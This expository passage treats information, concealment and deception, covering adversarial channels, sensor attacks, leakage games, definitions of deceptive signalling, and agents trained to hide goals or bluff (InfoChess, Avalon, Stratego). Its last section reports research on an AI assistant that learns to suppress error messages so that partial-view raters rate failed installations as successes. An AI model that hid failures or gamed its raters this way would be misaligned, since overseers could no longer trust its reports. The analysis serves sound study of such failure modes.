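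Flips are more damaging because the receiver can't see where they are. The adversary has to flip only half of the symbols on which the two codewords differ, since the received string is then equally far from both. This takes flips on a quarter of the symbols. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*, improved the attack by having the adversary flip some symbols at random while it waits. If it spends a fraction r of the codeword's length on random flips, it can afford to push over the last 4(p − r) of the codeword. Only the first part, a share α = 1 − 4(p − r), then carries information, and the adversary chooses r to make the capacity as small as possible:

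C = min α (1 − H(r/α))

An adversary allowed 200 flips makes about 24 of them in the first 295 symbols and the other 176 in the last 705. If it can flip fewer than about 8% of the symbols, it does best by making all its flips at random. Watching the symbols then gives it no advantage, so it does the same harm as chance.

Above that level, the harm depends on what the adversary knows. Chen and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the code but sees none of the codeword can't reduce the capacity below that of a random line. An adversary who sees each symbol only after a delay can't either, even if the delay is a tiny fraction of the codeword's length. These adversaries resemble the rival who jams the thermometer without knowing the temperature.

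Suresh, Ruzomberka and Love (2021), in *Stochastic-Adversarial Channels*, study a channel where an adversary erases a fraction p of the symbols and each remaining symbol is erased at random with probability q. The adversary can also see which symbols arrive. The capacity is (1 − 2p)(1 − q), or 0.48 when both are 20%. If the sender can see which symbols arrive too, the adversary can do no better than erase at random, and the capacity rises to 0.64. The sender can repeat each symbol until it arrives, so every erasure uses up one transmission wherever the adversary places it.

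This adversary aims only to disrupt, within a budget. It doesn't care which wrong message the receiver settles on, and it gains nothing by saving part of its budget. A department that wants a larger grant, by contrast, would rather have the finance office believe some falsehoods than others. Vora and Kulkarni's extraction capacity replaces the budget with such preferences.

### Captured sensors

A similar calculation applies to a controller that reads several sensors when an adversary has captured some of them and can make them report anything. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), if the sensors are noiseless, the controller can recover the exact state despite k captured sensors if and only if it could still do so no matter which 2k sensors were removed.

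To see why k spare sensors aren't enough, suppose that two states, s and s′, produce the same readings on all but 2k sensors. Split those 2k sensors into two groups of k. If the true state is s, an adversary who holds the first group can make it report what it would report in s′. If the true state is s′, an adversary who holds the second group can make it report what it would report in s. Every sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so the controller can't tell which state is true.

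If an opponent captures one of three thermometers in a room, the controller can use the reading on which the other two agree. With only two thermometers, the controller can detect that they disagree but can't tell which reading is false. If one of the two had merely broken and stopped reporting, the other would be enough. A controller can survive k silent failures as long as the remaining sensors are enough, whichever k fail.

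Noise makes this harder because even uncaptured thermometers disagree. Mishra and colleagues look for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, fit the estimate computed from that same group. This search can accept a captured sensor, but only if its false readings hardly increase the error. The long-run average error is then no larger than it would be if the captured sensors were known and removed, leaving the least informative set possible. No method can guarantee a smaller error, since the adversary can always make its sensors report zero. Given enough sensors, false readings therefore do no more lasting harm in the worst case than switching the captured sensors off. The result assumes that the adversary captures one fixed set of sensors and can't foresee the noise.

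### What one bit is worth

The definition of capacity assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that the sender can use very long codes. When an observer has to act on a single observation, as in most of the earlier examples, the same number of bits can differ greatly in usefulness.

Suppose someone hides an object in one of eight equally likely places, so a searcher starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. One informant always names four places that include the right one, which leaves 2 bits. Another names the exact place one time in three and otherwise knows nothing, which leaves 0 bits a third of the time and 3 bits the rest of the time, again an average of 2. Both informants provide 1 bit. The searcher's chance of finding the object depends on how many places there is time to search:

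| Places searched | Informant who names four places | Informant who is sometimes certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 67% |

Neither informant is better in general, because neither message is a garbling of the other in Blackwell's sense.

The number of bits still limits what a searcher can achieve. With 1 bit of information about eight equally likely places, the searcher's best single guess succeeds at least 25% and at most 63% of the time. An informant reaches the upper limit by naming the right place 63% of the time and a random wrong place otherwise. The upper limit follows from an inequality that Robert Fano proved in the 1950s, and it holds however the searcher interprets the message.

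### Training an agent to reveal less

Because mutual information doesn't refer to anyone's payoffs, a designer can use it without knowing who the observer will be. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent, Alice, who knows which of several goals will earn a reward. A second agent, Bob, will later have to infer the goal from watching her. Alice trains alone and has no model of Bob. She learns to maximize

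expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal, while a negative β penalizes her for it. To measure the information, the training program compares her policy for the current goal, π_g, with her average policy over all goals, π₀. The information is the average over the states she visits of

Σ π_g(a | s) log₂ (π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

where the sum runs over her possible actions. If there are two equally likely goals and she goes left for one and right for the other, π₀ is half left and half right, and the sum is 1 bit. If she goes up for both, it is 0. A second version of the method measures how much her position reveals, for observers who can't see her actions.

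In one experiment, the goal was in the top left or top right corner of a five-by-five grid. With β = 0.025, Alice signalled the goal with her first step by moving left or right. With β = −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning, which hid the goal for as long as possible without lengthening her route. Strouse and colleagues then fixed her policy and trained Bob to reach the same goal. They trained five Alices for each setting and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best Bob. He took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide the goal than when she had learned to share it. Without the extra term, Bob's results were in between, but closer to those with an Alice who shared the goal.

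In a second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide the goal. There were two doors, and she could open the right one with a key for that door or with a master key that was further away. Bob started closer to the doors, so he could win if he learned the goal early. When Alice took the shortest route, he beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and in those runs Bob beat or tied her in far fewer than half of the episodes.

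If Alice leaks no information, no observer can guess her goal better than chance. When she leaks some, the amount is a less reliable guide to how well an observer can guess. Strouse and colleagues argue that with two goals, minimizing the information is equivalent to minimizing Bob's chance of guessing correctly, because the entropy of a belief rises with the chance of a mistake. That relationship holds for a single belief but not for an average over several. If the goals are equally likely and Alice gives hers away half the time and reveals nothing otherwise, she leaks 0.5 bits on average and Bob guesses correctly 75% of the time. If her behaviour instead always points to one of the goals, and to the right one 89% of the time, she leaks the same 0.5 bits and incurs the same penalty, but Bob guesses correctly 89% of the time.

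The measure also doesn't account for when Bob learns something. If Alice goes left twice, the second step may count as another full bit even though Bob already knows the goal. And the designer has to choose β, which sets how much reward Alice will give up to leak one bit less. The right value of β depends on what Bob could do with the information. In the three-column game, for instance, the informed player did best by leaking 0.19 bits and earned nothing by leaking none.

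Making behaviour more random doesn't necessarily hide it better. In *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018) consider an observer who tries to estimate the probabilities in an agent's policy. They measure what each observed move reveals using Fisher information, which is low when even the best unbiased estimate would have a large error. In their example, an agent chooses between two branches, one of which leads to a second observable choice. To reveal the least, the agent should pick each option half the time at the second choice, but take the branch leading there only 38% of the time, because every visit gives the observer more data. A policy that maximized the entropy of the whole path would favour that branch because the second choice adds randomness.

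### When the leak is the payoff

In some security problems, the defender's only aim is to prevent a leak. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) studies zero-sum games in which the attacker's payoff is a measure of how much it learns about a secret. The main measure is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

Suppose a user's secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The user sends it to a server, which runs one of two programs to compare it with a bit that the attacker supplies. The first program returns 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ, and the second does the reverse. The attacker can read the result. If the attacker knows which program ran, the result reveals the secret. But if the user picks the program with a fair coin and keeps the choice hidden, the result is 0 half the time whatever the secret is, and the attacker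 can only guess. The user knows which program ran and can still use the result.

In an ordinary game, a random choice between two actions that each give the opponent a payoff of 1 also gives the opponent 1, but here it gives ½. Mixing hidden programs can reduce what the attacker learns but never increase it, because the attacker no longer knows how to read the output. These payoffs therefore violate the independence axiom of standard utility theory. Under that axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. An attacker prefers a line that always reports the secret bit correctly to one that is wrong 1% of the time. But if a hidden coin toss determines whether the line is replaced by one that always reports the opposite bit, the attacker learns nothing from the perfect line and can still use the imperfect one to guess correctly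 50.5% of the time.

A Nash equilibrium still exists in these games. The ordinary rule for averaging payoffs also works again if the attacker's guess counts as a move. An attacker who always guesses that the first program ran succeeds with probability 1 when it did and 0 when it didn't, so the average is ½ if a fair coin chooses the program.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, compare games in which the attacker sees which program ran with games in which it doesn't. In their example, the secret is again one bit, and the attacker enters 0 or 1. If the attacker knows the program, its chances of guessing the secret are:

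| | Attacker enters 0 | Attacker enters 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

When the attacker enters 1, program 0 returns the secret and program 1 returns the opposite bit two times in three. An attacker who knows that program 1 ran therefore reverses its output. If the choice is hidden, the attacker doesn't know whether to reverse it. The values of the game are:

| Who chooses first | Defender's choice visible | Defender's choice hidden |
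|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 5/7 |
| Both at once | 4/5 | 5/7 |
| Attacker | 2/3 | 1/2 |

When both choose at once, the defender runs program 0 two times in five if the program is visible and four times in seven if it is hidden. In the last case, the defender randomizes after seeing the attacker's entry, so that the output carries no information about the secret. If the attacker enters 1, for example, the defender runs program 0 a quarter of the time, and the output matches the secret exactly half the time.

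One application is to a program that compares a password with the correct one bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker can work out from the running time how many bits at the start were right. Checking every bit each time would fix this but is slow. The defender can instead check the bits in a random order, which helps most if the attacker can't find out the order.

Unlike a poker player, who varies bets with the card, the defender in these games doesn't vary the choice of program with the secret. The 2017 paper leaves that possibility to later work. The games also assume that the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, which would be wrong for a defender who minds some discoveries more than others.

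### Misinformation and deception

Mutual information is never negative, so it can't show whether a signal misled someone on a particular occasion. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way to do this in *Signals* (2010). *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains that he took David Lewis's model of a sender and a receiver and set it within information theory. In his account, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends misinformation and gains from it at the receiver's expense.

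This definition does not refer to intentions. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2017) point out that the traditional definition, which requires an intention to cause a false belief, excludes much deception among animals. Fireflies and butterflies, for example, have evolved to mislead predators or prey without intending anything.

However, Skyrms's definition also covers some cases in which nobody seems to be misled. Suppose one of four parts in a car is faulty, two in the engine and two in the brakes, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The mechanic knows which it is but says only "engine" or "brakes". A customer who knew the faulty part would replace only that part and get a payoff of 10, while the mechanic would get 2. A customer who hears "engine" replaces both engine parts and gets 8, while the mechanic gets 10. The customer does better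 this way than by replacing one engine part at random, which would be worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise.

Whichever part is faulty, the mechanic's word raises the probability the customer gives to a working part being the faulty one from 1/4 to 1/2, and the mechanic gains at the customer's expense. By Skyrms's definition, the mechanic therefore deceives the customer every time. Skyrms used such cases against Immanuel Kant's argument that a universal practice of lying for advantage would defeat itself. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) replies that such signals only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. The customer has learned something true, worth 1 bit, and the probability given to the part that is actually faulty has also doubled. By the narrow definition of deception used earlier, the mechanic conceals the fault without deceiving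 the customer.

In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez objects that even perfectly cooperative signalling can count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. The argument uses rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error is unavoidable when a message can contain only a limited number of bits. A sender and receiver with fewer signals than states have to use one signal for several states, and each such signal raises the probability of some states that do not obtain. If their interests differ a little, a fair compromise about how to group the states may favour the sender in some states and the receiver in others. Because Skyrms's definition applies to one signal at a time, it can then classify a signal as deceptive even though neither party is exploiting the other.

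A simple repair would be to count a signal as misleading only if it lowers the probability of the true state. Under this rule, the mechanic does not mislead, but neither does a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. Suppose that, of every 100 bushes, 9 hide a potential mate for a male firefly, 1 hides a predator, and 90 are empty. Mates and predators flash in the same way, so after a flash the male should assign a probability of 90% to a mate and 10% to a predator. A predator's flash has raised the probability of a mate from 9% to 90%, so it is correctly classed as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. But it has also raised the probability of the true state, a predator, from 1% to 10%.

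In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis say that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, that the sender is either the real thing or a mimic. They propose a new account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the predator's flash is still deceptive once the prey have adapted to it. The odds of a mate against a predator are 9 to 1 both before and after the flash, so the flash itself doesn't make the wrong one more likely.

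Measures of the overall error in the receiver's belief can also disagree about whether a signal reduced that error. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, and a signal leads the receiver to assign 12% probability to the true state and 88% to a single false one. The logarithmic loss falls from 3.32 to 3.06 bits because the receiver now assigns more probability to the true state, but the Brier loss rises from 0.90 to 1.55 because most of the probability is now concentrated on one false state.

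*Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* reviews several other definitions, including one based on information with negative value. Suppose a mate is worth 1 to the male firefly, a predator is worth −5, and predators send one flash in ten. Approaching a flash then gains him 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so flashes are useful to him, although a predator's flash is disastrous. If predators sent more than one flash in six, he would do better to ignore all flashes, and the predators' trick would stop working. This is a reason to take the population into account, as the paper's own definition does.

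Most of this disagreement is about which cases should be called deception. Once we know the strategies, the beliefs they lead to and the payoffs, we can work out what the firefly and the customer should do without deciding whether anyone deceived them. But the examples show that a change in belief isn't enough to identify deception. If the mechanic earned the same from either repair and had time to say only one word, "engine" would change the customer's belief in the same way but would no longer be deceptive under Skyrms's definition.

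### Where bits and payoffs agree

For an agent facing only chance, ranking two sources by bits never contradicts ranking them by payoff if one source is a garbling of the other. The garbled source never provides more bits and, by Blackwell's theorem, is never worth more. This covers many ordinary comparisons, such as the same sensor with more or less noise. A source that has zero mutual information with the state is a garbling of every other source and is worthless in every decision about the state.

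Payoffs can also be measured directly in bits. When the observer reports probabilities and pays a logarithmic loss, as in the game between the quizmaster and the contestant, each bit of information reduces the expected loss by 1. John Kelly found in 1956 that the same is true of a gambler who reinvests everything and wants the highest long-run growth rate. Suppose a bookmaker pays eight times the stake for naming the correct hiding place out of eight. A gambler who hears the four possible places splits the money equally among them and doubles it every time. A gambler with the other informant learns the exact place one time in three and multiplies the money by eight, and otherwise spreads it over all eight places and breaks even. Over three typical rounds, both gamblers multiply their money by eight, so the two informants are worth the same in the long run.

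The 2018 leakage paper allows any continuous measure of what the attacker knows, provided that extra information never lowers it on average. Every such measure equals the best expected payoff in some decision problem. Entropy corresponds to a problem with logarithmic loss, and the chance of a correct guess corresponds to searching one place. Choosing a measure therefore means specifying what the observer wants to use the information for.

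Even the agreement about garbling can fail when there is a second player with different interests, as it did for the firm that earned 7 less because it could see its rival's output.

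## Concealment in trained agents

Most of the players discussed so far knew the payoffs, and many also knew the opponent's strategy. A trained agent usually starts out knowing neither and learns from the results of many games. If a noisy sensor is the only obstacle, a longer record gives the agent more accurate estimates of the sensor's error rates. But much of a long record may describe strategies the opponent no longer uses if the opponent is also learning.

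Suppose the warehouse guard has a record of 1,000 nights on which every intruder took the front path. There were 240 alarms, and 160 were real. The intruders then discover the hedge and use it every time for the next 1,000 nights, when only 20 of the 100 alarms are real. Over all 2,000 nights, 180 of 340 alarms were real, or 53%, so a guard who trusts the whole record still searches after every alarm, even though only 20% of alarms are now real. A guard who looked only at the last 50 nights would notice the change sooner, but would be relying on about five alarms.

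Researchers can avoid this problem by treating the opponent's policy as fixed. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) does this for a form of chess in which players see only part of the board. Its program looks for the best reply to its opponents' policies instead of an equilibrium, so it can exploit their habits, but other opponents may not share them.

### A chess game about finding the king

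In most games with hidden information, a single move can gather information, conceal it and win material, so it is hard to tell how much each purpose contributed. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) removes captures from chess and scores players only on how well they locate the opposing king.

Each king starts on one of four back-row squares, picked at random. Every piece moves one square in any direction and shows its owner the squares around it. Rooks and bishops also reveal squares along the lines on which they would move in ordinary chess, and pawns block the opponent's lines of sight. On each of 25 turns, a player moves one piece other than the king, then moves the king, and then assigns each square a probability that the opposing king is there. The player's score for the turn is the probability assigned to the correct square. A player who can see the king scores 1, and one who spreads the probability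 evenly over 20 squares, including the right one, scores 0.05.

Murphy chose this rule partly so that human players could name one square instead of filling in 64 numbers. But the rule favours overconfident answers. A player who gives one square a 60% chance and another 40% expects to score 0.6 by naming the first, but only 0.52 by reporting both probabilities. Under a logarithmic score, the player would do best by honestly reporting both.

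Murphy wrote five simple agents and trained a sixth:

| Agent | How it moves its other pieces | How it moves its king | Its belief about the opposing king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | At random | Equal over all unseen squares |
| VisMax | To see as many new squares as possible | At random | Equal over all unseen squares |
| BeliefMax | To gain the most information | At random | Learned |
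| HidingVisMax | Like VisMax | To the square the opponent is least likely to see | Equal over all unseen squares |
| HidingBeliefMax | Like BeliefMax | To the square the opponent is least likely to see | Learned |
| Trained agent | Learned | Learned | Learned |

To gain the most information, an agent picks the move with the largest expected drop in the entropy of its belief. If the king is equally likely to be on any of 16 unseen squares, the entropy is 4 bits. A move that uncovers four of these squares has a ¼ chance of revealing the king, which would reduce the entropy to 0 bits. Otherwise, 12 squares remain and the entropy is 3.58 bits. The expected gain is 4 − ¾ × 3.58 = 1.31 bits.

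The learned belief comes from a neural network that Murphy trained on 10,000 games between Random and VisMax agents, using the king's true position as the correct answer. Both agents move their kings at random, so the network learned about kings that were hidden only by chance. Agents then used it against opponents that were trying to hide their kings.

### Hiding helps until someone learns the habit

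The agents differ in one skill at a time, so comparing their results separates the effect of hiding from the effect of finding. Replacing the equal belief with the learned one raised an agent's own score. Moving the king out of sight lowered the opponent's score, and against VisMax it also raised the entropy of the opponent's belief. HidingBeliefMax, which uses the learned belief and hides its king, was the strongest of the five simple agents.

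The sixth agent learned by reinforcement learning over 45,000 games, 30% of them against itself and the rest against the simple agents. Its reward was the difference between the players' scores on each turn. It ended up beating all the simple agents. Hiding the king had helped those agents against each other, but it was a handicap against the trained agent. BeliefMax came closest to beating the trained agent, ahead of HidingBeliefMax, and VisMax did slightly better against it than HidingVisMax did.

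Murphy suggests that the trained agent found a way to exploit the hiding agents' less random moves. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a king can step to eight squares, four of which the opponent can see. If the king moves at random, the opponent sees it half the time and otherwise has a one in four chance of guessing its square, so the opponent expects to score ½ + ½ × ¼ = 0.625. If the king always steps to the darkest square, an opponent who doesn't know this rule expects to score 0.25, but an opponent who does know it scores 1. If the king chooses at random among the four unseen squares, the opponent expects to score 0.25 whether or not it knows the rule.

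In InfoChess, the trained agent could use knowledge of where hiding kings tend to go only when moving its pieces, for example by aiming a rook there. It couldn't use that knowledge when guessing, because its guesses came from the same fixed belief network as BeliefMax's. The trained agent had also practised against these particular agents, with 35% of its games against the two that hide. A version of HidingBeliefMax that chose at random among several poorly visible squares would test whether predictability is the weakness. If so, hiding should help that version against the trained agent.

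### What belief entropy leaves out

A belief with low entropy is confident but can still be wrong, so Murphy also calculates each belief's average logarithmic loss against the king's true square. This loss stayed close to the belief's entropy in most pairings, which suggests that the learned beliefs were well calibrated. The two measures diverged in some games against the trained agent.

Agreement between the entropy of an agent's belief and its loss doesn't rule out a better belief. If an agent gives four squares a probability of ¼ each, its entropy is 2 bits. Its loss is also 2 bits whichever of the four the king is on, even if the king is on the same one every time. The agent's belief can therefore pass this check even when the hiding rule is completely predictable.

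A third measure uses only what the player sees. When the king stays hidden, the player learns that it is on one of the unseen squares but not which one. A network trained on these observations alone could learn how often the king appears in view, but it might never learn how hidden kings are distributed over the unseen squares. Murphy's network avoided this problem because it had the true positions during training, which an actual opponent wouldn't supply.

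By this measure too, the belief network predicted the trained agent poorly late in the game. Murphy takes this as a sign that the agent chooses moves that go against the network's predictions. The network stayed the same while the agent learned to play against opponents that relied on it, so the agent did not have to adapt to changes in the network.

### Asking for the enemy's position

In InfoChess, looking costs a player only the chance to make some other move. *Strategic Communication under Threat* studies a pursuit game in which looking is dangerous. A pursuer tries to get close enough to an evader before time runs out. At any moment the pursuer can ask for the evader's position, but the request also reveals the pursuer's own position, and the evader then shoots. The chance of a hit is

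2^(−r/rₑ)

where r is the distance between them and rₑ is the distance at which half the shots hit. At twice that distance a quarter of the shots hit, and at three times an eighth.

SHADOW, the program in this study, has one network for steering and another for deciding when to request the evader's location. A third predicts that location between requests and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The table compares SHADOW with pursuers that never request the location or do so at fixed intervals, over 500 test games against an evader that SHADOW also controls.

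| When the pursuer asks | Catches the evader | Gets shot | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Every 10 steps | 26.4% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| When SHADOW decides | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

SHADOW asks more often than the pursuer with a 40-step schedule but is shot less often, partly because it asks from further away. Its lead over the best schedule is a modest 4.4 percentage points, but a designer would first have to find that schedule, and waiting ten steps longer halves the success rate. SHADOW tends to ask when its prediction has been growing more uncertain.

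Both players learned during training, and the pursuer's results went through three phases. For about 7,500 games, it mainly learned to avoid being shot by making fewer requests. The evader then learned to escape, and the pursuer began to run out of time, although its own skills hadn't declined. During this phase, the average gap between its requests fluctuated between 2 and 35 steps. After about 14,500 games, the gap settled near 30 steps and the success rate rose above 60%. The researchers trained the prediction network alongside both players because predictions fitted to an earlier evader would have become outdated.

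In the same study, each reported position included a random error, and varying the size of this error had no significant effect on how often SHADOW succeeded. But replacing the evader with one trained by another method, LIAM, cut SHADOW's success rate from 62% to 29%.

### Finding and evading are different skills

A falling success rate could mean that the pursuer's predictions no longer fit, or that the new evader is better. *Strategic Communication under Threat* gives results for each pairing of five pursuers with four evaders, and averaging them helps to separate the two explanations:

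| Method | Average success as pursuer | How often pursuers catch it as evader |
|---|---|---|
| SHADOW | 47% | 49% |
| Fixed schedule | 40% | – |
| LIAM | 36% | 25% |
| P-DQN | 29% | 21% |
| MultiHead PPO | 27% | 49% |

SHADOW is the best pursuer but one of the two easiest evaders to catch. P-DQN is the hardest evader to catch, though it is a weak pursuer. Every pursuer has trouble with the LIAM evader, so most of SHADOW's drop against it is probably due to LIAM being a stronger opponent. But how well SHADOW's strategy suits a particular evader also matters, since SHADOW does slightly worse than the fixed schedule against LIAM (29% versus 32%) and better than the schedule against the other three evaders.

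The same study calculates the largest extra penalty per request that the pursuer could bear, without changing its behaviour, before its average payoff would fall below zero. This is the pursuer's average payoff when requests carry no penalty beyond the danger of exposure, divided by the average number of requests. The figure was 31.5 when neither player had a network for predicting the other's position, 52.1 when only the pursuer had one, 13.1 when only the evader did, and 42.3 when both did. The value of the same answer therefore depends on what each side can work out from it afterwards. An evader who has just learned the pursuer's position can use a prediction network to keep track of it.

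### Rewarding deception, or rewarding winning

In hidden-role games, such as Avalon, players belong to secret teams and try to infer each other's roles from their actions. One way to train an agent for such a game is to reward it for misleading the others. An earlier method, Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM), takes the probability of the agent's action given its true role and divides it by the probability assigned by an observer who doesn't know the role. The agent receives a bonus of −log ρ, where ρ is this ratio. Suppose the agent is a spy, an observer thinks this has probability ½, and the agent does something that spies do half the time and loyal players never do. Then ρ = ½/¼ = 2, and the bonus is −1 bit, even if the action wins the game.

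In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) reward the agent only for succeeding at the game. Their method, D-BOS, estimates each observer's belief about the agent's role and trains another network to predict the future reward from each set of beliefs. It then calculates how a small change in the agent's policy would alter these beliefs over the next k steps, and adjusts the policy to shift them towards those with higher predicted reward. The agent can learn to hide its role from opponents and reveal it to allies, or to do neither, depending on which earns more reward.

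The table gives the shaping agent's win rates, with standard errors. Avalon has two spies and three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, one agent tries to kill a general before four others can rescue him, and a sixth has a separate role.

| Training method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only (PPO) | 34.3% ± 3.2 | 10.1% ± 4.2 |
| Bonus for misleading (BBM) | 24.3% ± 9.8 | 4.7% ± 1.1 |
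| D-BOS, 1 step ahead | 36.3% ± 11.0 | 18.5% ± 7.3 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 42.3% ± 8.8 | 20.5% ± 13.8 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 41.3% ± 3.9 | 6.6% ± 1.6 |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead, separate model of each observer | 55.7% ± 4.8 | – |

Agents with a bonus for misleading did worse than those without one in both games and in a third game about collecting coins. Sane and colleagues attribute this to the agents behaving so cautiously that observers notice. A simpler explanation is that the bonus rewards them for giving up wins in exchange for secrecy, as the penalty on leaked bits did in the experiments with Alice and Bob. But the evidence that the bonus does harm is weak, because none of the three differences is much more than one standard error.

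Modelling each observer separately gives the clearest improvement. In Avalon it raised the win rate by 21 points over ordinary training, more than three standard errors. The other versions of D-BOS assume that every observer sees what the agent sees, so the agent can't plan to tell allies and opponents different things.

Looking further ahead helps only while the model of the observers is accurate. Sane and colleagues prove that if each step introduces an error of at most ε in the log probabilities, the estimated belief can be off by up to 2kε in total after k steps. In Rescue-the-General, where the agent must interpret images, the win rate fell from about 20% to 7% when k increased from 3 to 5.

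All the agents in these experiments learned together, and the method uses the agent's own policy to calculate what observers will infer. An observer with other ideas about how spies behave would draw different conclusions from the same action. Sane and colleagues leave open whether the learned strategies work against unfamiliar opponents.

In 2025 Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version of the hidden-role game Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and the players discuss whom to vote out. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. An impostor's wins alone couldn't have shown this, since they also depend on how easily the crewmates are fooled.

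### Bluffing in Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces. The opponent can see where each piece stands but learns its rank only when it fights. According to notes by chrisg777 (2025) on a lecture by Samuel Sokota, there are about 10³³ possible starting positions. This rules out the usual approach in poker programs, which is to keep a probability for every hand the opponent might hold.

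Google DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. It learned by playing against itself. According to *Stratego Master*, each round of training used a regularization term based on an earlier version of the program, which limited how far the new strategy could move. The researchers then updated this reference version and repeated the process until it no longer changed. The aim was to settle on a Nash equilibrium instead of endlessly adapting to the latest opponent. DeepNash won 97.1% of its games against other programs and 84% against human experts on the Gravon website, where it ranked third in April 2022.

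DeepNash moved weak pieces as though they were strong, and strong pieces as though they were weak. Nobody had to program this behavior, because a program that plays against itself can discover from its results that bluffing helps a player win. Bluffing works in Stratego for the same reason as in Kuhn's poker game. It is still hard to tell which moves are bluffs. Murphy points out that some of DeepNash's moves resemble human bluffs, while others may balance material against information in ways that are hard to measure.

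*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays well above this level and cost a few thousand dollars to train. One network arranges the pieces, another chooses moves, and a third estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the state of the board. During a game, the program uses these estimates to generate plausible hidden arrangements, plays each one forward for some moves, and favors moves that lead to better positions. chrisg777 notes that DeepNash did no such search.

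Ataraxos played 163 million training games, about one thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego*. Its training made large changes to the strategy early and smaller ones later, to keep the strategy from cycling. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it.

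Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 in a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The program's strategy stayed fixed throughout the series, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

By the test for strategic concealment, Ataraxos's pieces were only statistically hidden during the series, because nothing Niemeijer did could change the program's strategy. Niemeijer faced a very complicated but stable source of uncertainty, like the frozen opponents in reconnaissance blind chess. During training, however, a way of hiding pieces that the program's opponent learned to see through would lose games and become less common. This adaptation ended before the match, but it had shaped how Ataraxos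 hid its pieces, which is why the program's fixed strategy helped Niemeijer so little. The hiding kings in InfoChess, by contrast, followed a rule that no opponent had ever tested.

### Ratings from people who see only part of the result

In all these games, the agent has an opponent, and hiding information helps it win. Training can also produce concealment when the only other party is a person who rates the agent's work but can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem.

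Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. The rater sees only a log, which normally shows an error message when the installation fails. The rater gives 1 for a clean log and 0 for one with an error, so the assistant's average rating is 0.5. During training, the assistant sometimes, by chance, uses a command that suppresses error messages. Those attempts always get a 1, so training makes the command more common. The average rating climbs towards 1, but half the installations still fail.

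Nobody has told the assistant to deceive anyone, and it doesn't need to represent what the rater believes. The rater's limited view becomes a problem because training selects whatever looks good to the rater. The log was accurate at first, so the limited view would do no harm if the assistant's behaviour stayed the same. An optimal assistant may also hide things from its user, as in the software versions example, but there the filtering improved the user's choice.

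Lang and colleagues express the general problem as a sum:

average rating = true value + overestimates − underestimates

If the policy with the highest average rating has a lower true value than the best policy, its rating must contain more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better by increasing overestimates, as in the case of the suppressed errors. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimates but makes the work itself worse. For example, an assistant might always succeed at a task worth 1 but get a rating of only 0.5 because the rater sees no sign of success. If it also writes a detailed report, and doing so lowers the true value by 0.2, the rating might rise to 0.8. The rating would then be accurate, but the result would be worse than without the report.

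A rater who learns about the suppressed messages can correct for them, but the assistant still has an incentive to hide failures. If it hides a fraction s of them, a clean log means success with probability 1/(1 + s), the same formula as for the Monty Hall host with a preference. If the rater gives clean logs this rating, the average rating over all logs is 0.5 whatever s is. However, a hidden failure still gets a higher rating than a visible one, which gets 0, so further training keeps increasing s. Eventually every log is clean and gets a rating of 0.5. The rater started with a false belief about the failures and now has a correct belief about how common they are, but can't identify any of them.

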